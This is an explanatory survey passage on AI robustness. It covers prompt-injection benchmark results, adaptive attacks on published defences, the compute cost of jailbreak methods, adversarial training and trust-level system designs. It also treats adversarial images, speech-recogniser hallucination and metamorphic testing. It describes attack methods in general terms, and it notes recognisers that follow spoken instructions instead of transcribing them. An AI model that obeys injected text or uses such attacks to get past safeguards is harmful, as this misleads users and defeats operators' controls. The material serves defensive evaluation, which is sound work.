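Recent models from the largest developers resist most known injections. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself, and 97.13% of indirect injections, which arrive in outside material. The model therefore failed hundreds of times more often on indirect injections, which matter most for agents.

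Anthropic tests its models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions. The Decoder reports that adversaries given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate test with 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark.

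Attack success rates can vary greatly with the number of attempts and the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. If the attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded in every case. Evidently, every attempt failed in some cases, while in others an attack succeeded quickly.

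Comparisons between companies are unreliable because the scores measure whole systems, including any safeguards around the model. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard blocking software, which can pass a suspicious request to an older model. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include different safeguards.

### Adaptive attackers

A fixed list of attacks tests whether a defence stops those attacks, but a real adversary can study the defence and look for an attack that isn't on the list. Anthropic notes that models used in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because people tailored its attacks to them. A newer model may therefore look more robust partly because nobody has yet designed attacks for it.

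Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Evaluators should therefore assume, as cryptographers have long done, that the adversary knows how the defence works. A defence that withstands a strong adaptive search may still have an undiscovered weakness, but the evidence in its favour is much better.

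### Counting the adversary's effort

If one model fails on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the computation that an attack needs. One forward pass takes about $2NL$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ the number of tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a 250-token response, that is about 4 trillion operations. The total also includes computing any gradients, running any model that helps write the attack, and running the judge model used to check whether the attack worked.

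For each limit $\lambda$ on the number of steps, the tester records the share of attacks that succeed, $\hat R(\lambda)$, and the average computation spent on each request, $\bar C(\lambda)$. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. A useful summary is the computation at which half of the attacks succeed:

$$C_{50} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda) : \hat R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}$$

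Ehghaghi and colleagues used 200 harmful requests that models should refuse. For three kinds of attack, the table gives $C_{50}$ in trillions of operations and, in brackets, the success rate after ten steps.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, early stage | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, final stage | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
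| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B, safety-trained | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Tulu 3 became easier to attack in the later stages of its training. The last stage rewards answers that software can check, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of training can make models easier to distract. Safety training made Qwen3 harder to attack by rewriting but easier to attack by gradient search. An adversary would choose the method that takes the least effort, which was the templates for every model in the table. Safety training raised the effort needed to reach 50% with templates by only about 16%.

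Attacking the larger Qwen2.5 model with gradient search took 20 times as much computation as attacking the smallest one. Much of this increase arises because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes more computation. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the attack needed 20 times as many attempts. Computation is also an imperfect measure of what an adversary spends, since someone attacking a hosted service pays its prices or uses a free account.

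Researchers disagree about whether the cost of an attack should count as protection. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a day on a cluster of rented processors can break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that most adversaries want a return on their money, so a high cost can deter them. That argument is reasonable if every attack needs a new search, but it is much weaker for prompt injection, where one successful email can work on thousands of inboxes.

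### Adversarial training

Developers can use attacks to improve a model. Adversarial training looks for damaging inputs, trains the model to handle them correctly, and repeats the search on the improved model. In mathematical terms, it chooses the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L_\theta(x', y)\right]$$

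For text, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the developer trains on the worst inputs that a search finds. This gives no guarantee about other inputs and requires a new search for each round of training. It can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. In Robey's experiments with image classifiers, putting more weight on robustness raised accuracy on adversarial images but lowered it on clean ones.

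Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial examples of distracting tasks and improved their robustness by more than 50 points on difficult ones. But they tested the models on inserted tasks drawn at random from existing collections, which is a weaker test than attacks by an adversary who knows about the training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) addresses this weakness by training the attacker too. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, learns through self-play to find weaknesses in other models so that OpenAI can fix them before release. OpenAI says such a system is necessary because the commonly used robustness tests are no longer hard enough for its latest models.

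### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Even a well-trained model reads instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the network reliably separates them. Developers therefore add safeguards around the model. Anthropic, for example, checks incoming material for signs of injection and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous actions. If each check independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. But an adaptive attacker will look for text that defeats both, so the real figure could be much higher.

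A stricter approach takes the decision to act away from the model. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) gives each input a trust level according to where it came from, with the operator's instructions at the top, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Four rules do most of the work:

1. Ordinary program code assigns the level, and nothing written in the text can raise it.
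2. Anything that combines several inputs receives the lowest of their levels.
3. The most trusted instruction determines which task the system performs.
4. The system carries out an action only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough.

Since there are only a few levels, Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that untrusted text can't change the task or authorise an action. The proof holds however the model behaves, but it assumes that the operator labels the sources correctly and that nobody has tampered with the code that enforces the rules.

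The proof covers the system's actions, but not the text the model writes. A malicious web page can't make the system send money, but it may still put a false statement into a summary, and a person may act on it. To reduce this risk, the model first rewrites untrusted material as plain statements without commands. With Gemma 4 26B, this step and clearly labelling sources raised the share of injections that failed to affect the answer from 27% to 94%. Under adaptive attack, the share was 87% and the guarantee about actions still held.

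The rewriting needs an extra forward pass for each untrusted source, and it lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 4%. The rules also make an agent less useful. A user may want the agent to do whatever a colleague asks in an email, but under this design the agent can't treat the email as authorisation, so the user has to give the instruction directly.

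## Noise and manipulation in images and speech

A digital image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each point. An adversary can change every number by an amount too small for anyone to notice, as with the sound waves described earlier.

### Many tiny changes

Let $\delta$ be a change to an image $x$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss. For small changes,

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

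The most common size limit lets each number change by at most $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The approximate loss rises most, by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, when every number moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels contains 338,688 numbers. Suppose every gradient entry has size 0.0001 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, the standard limit mentioned earlier. If all the changes point in the harmful direction, the loss rises by about 1.06, which cuts the probability of the right answer to roughly a third of what it was. If each change has a random direction, most of them cancel, and the loss typically moves by only 0.002. A model can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail on a chosen pattern of the same size.

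The other usual limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used limits of 8/255 per number and 128/255 in Euclidean length for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. The Euclidean limit allows a change of 128 levels to a single number, or about 2.3 levels to all 3,072 numbers in an image. Neither limit measures how much an image's meaning changes. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can exceed both limits, although a viewer would see no difference.

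For speech, testers often state the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB they have equal power.

### Blur, weather and compression

In a vision-language model, an encoder converts patches of an image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the user's text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models of this kind with 49 types of image change, most of them at three levels of severity. The table shows the average drop in accuracy for nine of the models on 869 questions from MMBench, a test that depends heavily on the image.

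| Change | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 3.2 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Upside-down image | 10.3 |

Turning the image upside down lowered scores more on average than severe fog, frost, snow, rain or JPEG compression did. The most damaging change, typically a strong form of resampling (recomputing the pixels at a different resolution), lowered each model's score by between 26 and 34 points. At the lowest severity, most changes lowered scores by a point or less.

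How bad an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much it will reduce a model's performance. Saxena and colleagues suggest that glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, disrupts the patches the encoder processes, while darkening leaves shapes intact. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that vision models rely on texture, which blur removes. Neither explains why mild glass blur sometimes does more harm than strong glass blur.

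Some of these changes don't preserve meaning. Mirroring an image reverses the answer to "Which cup is on the left?", and inverting its colours changes the answer to "What colour is the car?" The losses in those rows probably overstate the models' lack of robustness.

To compare tests that depend on the image to different degrees, Saxena and colleagues divide the loss by the benefit of having an image at all:

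$$\text{RCE} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{changed}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy. Mild glass blur removed about 17% of the image's benefit on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, a test of expert reasoning, the same blur lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points but removed about 45% of the benefit, because the models could answer many of those questions without the image.

### Images chosen to mislead

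Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, with full access to its gradients. Changing pixel values by at most 8/255 reduced its accuracy on a set of questions about images from 75% to 26%. A stronger attack within the same limit reduced it to zero, so testing with only the first attack would have overstated the model's robustness.

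The next table gives averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests. The caption score measures overlap with human captions. The attacks are the stronger kind. A robust encoder is one trained adversarially on a very large collection of captioned images.

| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
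| Ordinary encoder, with adversarial training of the rest | 54.8 | 0 | 36.6% | 0% |
| Robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust encoder, with adversarial training of the rest | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Adversarially training the other components made things worse when the encoder was fragile, presumably because they couldn't recover information the encoder had lost. Even the best model answered far fewer questions correctly under attack than on clean images.

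Adding moderate random noise to each image before the model processed it barely affected performance on clean images, but restored much of the ordinary model's performance under attack. The attack relies on a precise pattern, which the noise disrupts. The defence held when the attacker knew that the model would add noise and averaged over many noisy copies. But Malik and colleagues warn that it would not stop a fully adaptive attacker. Under suitable conditions, averaging the model's answers over randomly noised copies can provide a certificate of robustness.

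Adversarial images, like adversarial typos, can transfer to models whose parameters the adversary doesn't know. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a slightly altered image of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants. These examples were chosen, so they show that such attacks can work on recent commercial models, but not how often. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports success rates of up to 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini with changes of up to 16 levels, and lower rates when the changes were limited further.

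Attack success also varies greatly between models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested attacks meant to make a model treat its input as a particular unrelated image, and found success rates of about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision and over 45% for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B. Phi may be robust, or this search method may just work poorly on it.

### Why speech recognisers invent text

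Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, writes its transcript one token at a time, as a language model does. Bayes' rule gives an idealised account of how such a system should choose a transcript $y$ for a recording $a$:

$$p(y \mid a) \propto p(a \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the text fits the sound, and the second measures how common the text is. Very few texts fit clear speech. With silence or noise, no sentence fits much better than any other, so the most probable sentence is a common one, such as "thank you for watching". An empty transcript would fit better, but a model trained on few silent recordings may not have learned to produce one.

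In the best-known study of this failure, from 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a collection that includes speakers with aphasia, a language disorder. Zolkepli (2026) reports in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. Transcripts of speakers with longer pauses contained more invented text.

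A rate of 1% on recordings of speech is a poor guide to the rate on recordings without speech. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3, a later version, wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of room noise (61.9%) and for 97% of 600 music clips. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate was 100% on both. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same model wrote something for only 40.3% of non-speech recordings. The rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of sounds and settings. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) showed that adding sounds before or after speech can also cause hallucinations in clips that Whisper had originally transcribed correctly.

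### Noise, missing sound and unusual speech

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate, which compares it with a correct transcript of $N$ words:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words. Invented text mostly adds insertions, so the rate can exceed 100%.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognisers, five of which pass the encoded sound to a language model pretrained on text. Background noise did only moderate harm. At 0 dB, the error rate rose from 4.7% to 7.4% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, one of the five, and from 7.8% to 12.1% for Whisper large-v3. Silencing scattered chunks that made up 30% of the recording raised the rates to 33.9% and 36.8%.

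The kind of error also depended on the system. With 30% of the sound missing, the small version of Whisper inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in repetitive loops, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted 1,353. A stronger language model therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more inserted words. But two other recognisers with language models also produced loops, which Ginjala and colleagues attribute to heavy compression of the sound before it reaches the language model.

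Whisper large-v3 also invented text for clear speech in some accents. For Indian accents, it inserted 9.6 words per 100 spoken, compared with 1.0 for US accents. The smaller medium version inserted 1.5 per 100 for Indian accents. One speaker's "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". However, repetition loops made up 43% of the 495 inserted words. Because a few long loops can add many words, the share of recordings affected may be much lower than these rates suggest.

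Speech recognisers built on language models have their own kinds of failure. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes systems that translate speech without being asked, leave out large parts of it, or follow a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it, a failure that resembles prompt injection.

Dysarthria, a disorder that affects control of the muscles used in speech, makes speech hard to transcribe even for recent systems. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, compared 25 of them. The best had a word error rate of 13.4%, and Whisper large-v3 was close behind at 14.4%. Each recording's error rate was capped at 100%, so these figures may understate runaway output.

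Moure and colleagues also gave ten models information about the speaker's diagnosis and manner of speaking. This made almost no difference to the transcriptions or made them worse, with one exception. One model had been describing the recordings instead of transcribing them, and a structured prompt corrected this. Further training on dysarthric speech worked much better, cutting one model's error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who were not in the training data. Adding the clinical information after this training brought no significant overall gain.

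*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of business calls in which people marked text that speech recognisers had invented. The seven recognisers invented text in 21% to 44% of the clips, but these are not everyday rates, because the researchers picked clips on which the systems disagreed. The collection is more useful for testing detectors. The best detector, which uses Whisper's internal state, caught 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and only 53.9% of the transcripts it flagged contained any.

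### Teaching a recogniser to stay silent

A developer can train a speech recogniser to output an empty transcript for recordings without speech. One Malay version of Whisper, whose training included such recordings, output words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips. But it had also become less likely to output words for real speech. When people actually said the phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate, it recovered only 41.1% of them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

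Zolkepli therefore added synthetic recordings of those phrases to teach the model when to write them as well as when not to. With these recordings, the model invented words less often on real recordings without speech in 31 of 33 comparisons, and recovered more of the spoken phrases in 32. The version Zolkepli presents as the best wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips, down from 26, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without speech, down from 99.9%.

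That version is one of the exceptions. Without the synthetic speech, the same training reduced invention on the real recordings to 15.0%, but recovery fell to 51.1%. The improvement also came with worse ordinary transcription, as the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398.

### From a prompt to a picture

To train a diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, a developer takes a clean image $x_0$ and adds random noise $\epsilon$ from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution:

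$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step $t$ sets the amount of noise through $\bar\alpha_t$, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy image and $t$ as input and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the software removes part of the predicted noise at each step.

In a text-to-image model, a text encoder first turns the prompt into lists of numbers, $c$, which the network uses at every step. Many systems strengthen the effect of the prompt by making two predictions, with and without it, and exaggerating the difference:

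$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)]$$

If $w$ is 7.5 and a misspelling shifts the prediction made with the prompt by 0.02, the combined prediction shifts by 0.15. Multiplying by $w$ makes the picture follow its prompt more closely, but it also amplifies the effect of the encoder's mistakes.

If the text encoder can't recover "horse" from a misspelt "hrose", the picture may show something else. A plain image generator returns only a picture, so the user gets no restated prompt or clarifying question. Some services first use a language model to rewrite the prompt, which can correct the spelling but can also change the request.

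With an ambiguous prompt such as "a bat on a table", the starting noise may decide whether the picture shows an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and some pictures may mix the two. A high $w$ tends to make pictures less varied, so the less common reading may never appear. Several pictures showing different readings would often be more useful to the user than four similar ones.

An adversary can look for wording that the text encoder represents much like a forbidden request but that a word filter doesn't recognise. To measure the effect of changing a prompt, a tester should generate pictures from the original and changed prompts using the same starting noise, so that differences in the noise don't affect the comparison.

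### Noise that diffusion models have not met

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise, but it learns to remove only the kind of noise added during training. If the training photographs are grainy, the model learns the grain as part of the picture and reproduces it. An unexpected disturbance partway through generation can also cause errors in the image, because the amount of noise no longer matches the step number.

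One remedy for bad training images is to change the loss. The usual squared error gives extreme examples a lot of influence, so *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss* (2024) replaces it with a loss designed to be less sensitive to them. In *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) instead adapt adversarial training.

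A robust classifier should give the same output for a slightly altered image, a property called invariance. A network that predicts noise should instead change its output to match the alteration. If the noise at one pixel is 0.5 and an adversary adds 0.1, the network should predict 0.6. An invariant network would still predict 0.5 and leave the extra 0.1 in the image. When Briglia and colleagues trained a generator to be invariant on CIFAR-10, it failed to learn the images.

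They demand equivariance instead, which means that the output should change by exactly the amount added to the input. With $\delta$ measured in the same units as the noise, the training loss is

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2 + \lambda_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta,t)-[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta]\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and $\lambda_t$ sets the weight of the new term. For each training example, the procedure starts with a random $\delta$, uses the gradient to find a direction that strongly changes the network's output, moves $\delta$ one step in that direction, and keeps the result within a size limit. The limit is larger at noisier timesteps.

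The main experiments added strong Gaussian noise to 90% of the training images without labeling which ones were noisy. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of clean real ones, so lower is better.

| Image collection | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Noisy, ordinary training | Noisy, adversarial training |
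|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small objects) | 7.2 | 28.7 | 102.7 | 24.8 |
| CelebA (faces) | 3.5 | 19.8 | 96.0 | 16.5 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 9.9 | 57.1 | 95.9 | 44.3 |

Adversarial training greatly improves results on noisy data but greatly worsens them on clean data. Briglia and colleagues call the increase in FID on clean data slight, but it is fourfold on CIFAR-10 and more than fivefold on the other two datasets. They acknowledge that the method smooths away fine detail. On all three datasets, it gave better scores with noisy images than with clean ones, which suggests that it removes real detail when there is little noise to remove.

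Random changes take less computation than adversarial ones but worked much worse. On CIFAR-10 with the stronger noise, random changes gave an FID of 68.0, better than ordinary training. With the weaker noise, they gave 79.2, worse than the 58.1 of ordinary training, despite the paper's statement that random changes also beat the baseline by a wide margin.

Briglia and colleagues also attacked the generation process, with full access to the network. When the attack altered the developing image at half of the 1,000 steps, the FID was 131.7 for the ordinary model and 52.0 for the adversarially trained one. Altering every step ruined the pictures from both models. Someone who can only type a prompt can't make such changes, so the test is better evidence of the stability of the process than of the safety of a public service.

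Adversarial training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, but generating a picture took no longer. The adversarially trained model also produced fewer near-copies of its training images and worked better with fewer steps. At 300 steps instead of 1,000, its FID on CIFAR-10 was 37.9, compared with 224.4 for the ordinary model. The main experiments used images of at most 256 by 256 pixels and no text prompts, so they don't show whether the method would help a generator handle misspelt or ambiguous requests.

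## Testing without an answer key

A program can misspell or reword a million questions overnight to test a language model, but somebody has to know the right answer to each one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any procedure that decides whether an output is acceptable. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives several reasons the problem is severe for language models. Failures can be rare and depend on small details of wording, so a tester may need millions of inputs to find them. Many requests have more than one acceptable answer, and labellers may disagree. Companies often build services on ready-made models without collecting training data, so they have no labelled examples to test on.

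A judge model can mark the answers, but it may make the same mistakes as the model under test. Testers can also compare a model's answers with one another, or write questions so they know in advance what a right answer must look like.

### Metamorphic relations

T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998. For example, someone testing a program that squares numbers may not know the square of 7,391, but does know that −7,391 must have the same square. If the program gives two different results, at least one is wrong.

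A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind. It consists of a relation between inputs, $\mathcal{R}_i$, that implies a relation between outputs, $\mathcal{R}_o$:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

Here $f$ is the system under test, $x_1$ is the source input and $x_2$ is the follow-up input, which a program usually makes by altering $x_1$. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, describe a tool that runs such tests on language models, and give an example with GPT-4o:

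1. The source input is a passage, "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", with the question "What geological features formed by glaciers?" The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it can't answer.
2. The tool adds random spaces to the text to make the follow-up input. The relation requires the same answer.
3. The model answers "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" to the follow-up.
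4. The tool compares the two answers, finds that they differ and reports a violation.

The tool needs no answer key, but it also can't tell which answer is wrong. In this case it is the second, because the passage mentions only that glaciers form in cirques. (Glaciers do in fact carve cirques, but the model was supposed to rely on the passage.)

Not every relation requires the same answer. The table gives four kinds.

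| Required outcome | Change to the input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Paraphrase | "The film was good" becomes "It was a good film", and the sentiment score should stay the same |
| Different answer | Add a negation | "The film was good" becomes "The film was not good", and the score should change |
| Stronger answer | Add an emphasising adverb | "The film was good" becomes "The film was extremely good", and the score should rise |
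| Opposite answer | Swap the names in a one-way relationship | If Ann is Bob's parent, then Bob is Ann's child |

Only tests that require a change can expose a model that gives every film review the same score.

### Half a million tests

For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the largest study of the method, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks. They collected 191 relations from these papers, covering 24 tasks, and implemented 36 of them. They used these to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old, on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text. With 1,000 sampled inputs per task, they ran 561,267 tests, each comparing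 a model's answers to a source input and its follow-up.

On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied far more between relations than between models, from 0% to 80%. The relation with the highest rate swaps the names in a one-way relationship, and Cho and colleagues list it among those with few false alarms.

A violation doesn't always mean that the model made a mistake. The three authors checked 937 violations by hand (the paper also gives the number as 967) and judged about 62% of them to be real faults. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often a test exposed a real fault:

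$$0.18 \times 0.62 \approx 0.11$$

This 11% could be well off because the study checked three violations from every combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that was rarely violated counted as much as one that was violated thousands of times. Suppose one relation is violated in 400 of 1,000 tests, and 30% of those violations are real faults, while another is violated in 40 of 1,000, and 90% are real. Checking equal numbers from each suggests that 60% of violations are real, and multiplying by the overall violation rate of 22% gives an estimated fault rate of 13%. The true rate is 156 real faults in 2,000 tests, or about 8%. In the actual study, the error could go in either direction.

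Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times to find out how much chance had contributed to the failures. Counting the original run, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. About 8% never failed again. Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That is fair for most of these tests, but 38% failed in five or fewer of the ten runs, so a single failure is weak evidence of a lasting fault. They also didn't rerun the tests that had passed, some of which would presumably fail on another run.

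The test questions came from datasets with answer keys, which allowed a comparison with ordinary testing. The table shows the approximate share of all tests in each category.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The relations flagged only about a quarter of the cases where the source answer was wrong. In the rest, the model's answers to the source and the follow-up were consistent, typically because both were wrong in the same way.

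The 11% in the lower left corner are violations that the answer key for the original question would not have caught. The match with the earlier estimate is a coincidence. Cho and colleagues present these violations as evidence that the two methods complement each other, but some of them are false alarms. Also, if a relation requires the follow-up to have the same answer as the original, a tester who has the key can use it to mark both. The method is therefore most valuable where no key exists.

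### False alarms

The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a faulty rewrite, which changed the meaning when it shouldn't have or changed too little when the answer was supposed to differ. For example, one rewrite misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile.

Some rewrites suit one task but not another. The 2026 survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* gives the rule that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the predicted sentiment. This rule is reasonable if the model only labels reviews as positive or negative. If it gives a numerical score, changing "great" to "superb" may rightly raise the score.

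Other false alarms came from how answers were compared. Cho and colleagues used a small model to score how similar free-form answers were in meaning, and counted two answers as the same above 0.8 and as different below 0.4. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the software failed to match "unknown" with a longer reply that meant the same thing. In naming relationships, 24% arose because a question had several right answers. For instance, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

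Repeating a test doesn't filter out false alarms caused by rewrites that change the question. Of these false alarms, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. They recur because a good model will answer the changed question differently from the original in every run.

A better remedy is to check each rewrite before counting the result. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used a model that estimates the probability that one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. They computed this in both directions and kept the lower value:

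$$m(x, x') = \min\,[\,P(x \text{ entails } x'),\; P(x' \text{ entails } x)\,]$$

Entailment has to be checked in both directions because "The hotel was clean and cheap" entails "The hotel was clean", but not the reverse. A second filter removed rewrites that were much less probable than the original under a language model, using probability as a rough measure of fluency.

Chen and Besenk deleted the most influential word from each film review in a set. This changed the classification by DistilBERT, a small classifier, 17.57% of the time, but only 1.71% of the rewrites both changed the classification and passed the filters. Much of the apparent fragility was therefore spurious, since deleting an influential word can change a review's meaning, as when "boring" is deleted from "A boring and predictable movie".

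The filters also make mistakes. In a sample from all the tests, people judged that 94.7% of the rewrites accepted by the entailment filter kept the right label, compared with about 82% before filtering. But they also approved 66 of the 108 rewrites it rejected. The true failure rate in the film-review test is therefore probably between 1.71% and 17.57%. The entailment filter also had a low threshold, accepting any score above 0.08. In one of the paper's examples, praise for "a fresh perspective" became "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and scored 0.65. The fluency filter is unsuitable for studying typing errors because it would reject many ordinary typos.

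Relations that leave little room for a change of meaning can work even better. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with reasoning problems written in formal logic, transforms them by rules that provably preserve meaning, and translates the results into English. For instance, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". A model told that Tweety is a bird should still conclude that Tweety can fly. Swapping words is riskier. If "My car has four wheels" becomes "My vehicle has four wheels", it no longer follows that the speaker owns a car.

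Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, violated between 21% and 29% of the relations when tested on 3,091 pairs of problems. An audit of 360 violations found five false alarms, or 1.4%, compared with 38% in the sample that Cho and colleagues checked. The actual rate of false alarms may be somewhat higher, because people examined only the 54 cases that a language model had flagged as suspicious.

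The method applies to fewer requests, since most can't be written in formal logic. It also misses errors when both answers in a pair are wrong but agree, which happened in 10% to 29% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt.

False alarms matter less when a tester tracks changes over time. Terragni recommends running the same tests whenever the model or prompt changes and watching the violation rate. Faulty tests will probably add a similar number of violations each time, so a sudden rise is still a useful warning.

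### Behavioural checklists

A metamorphic relation provides a way to check answers, but the tester still has to decide which abilities to test. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a method called CheckList, in which testers fill in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers.
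- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction.

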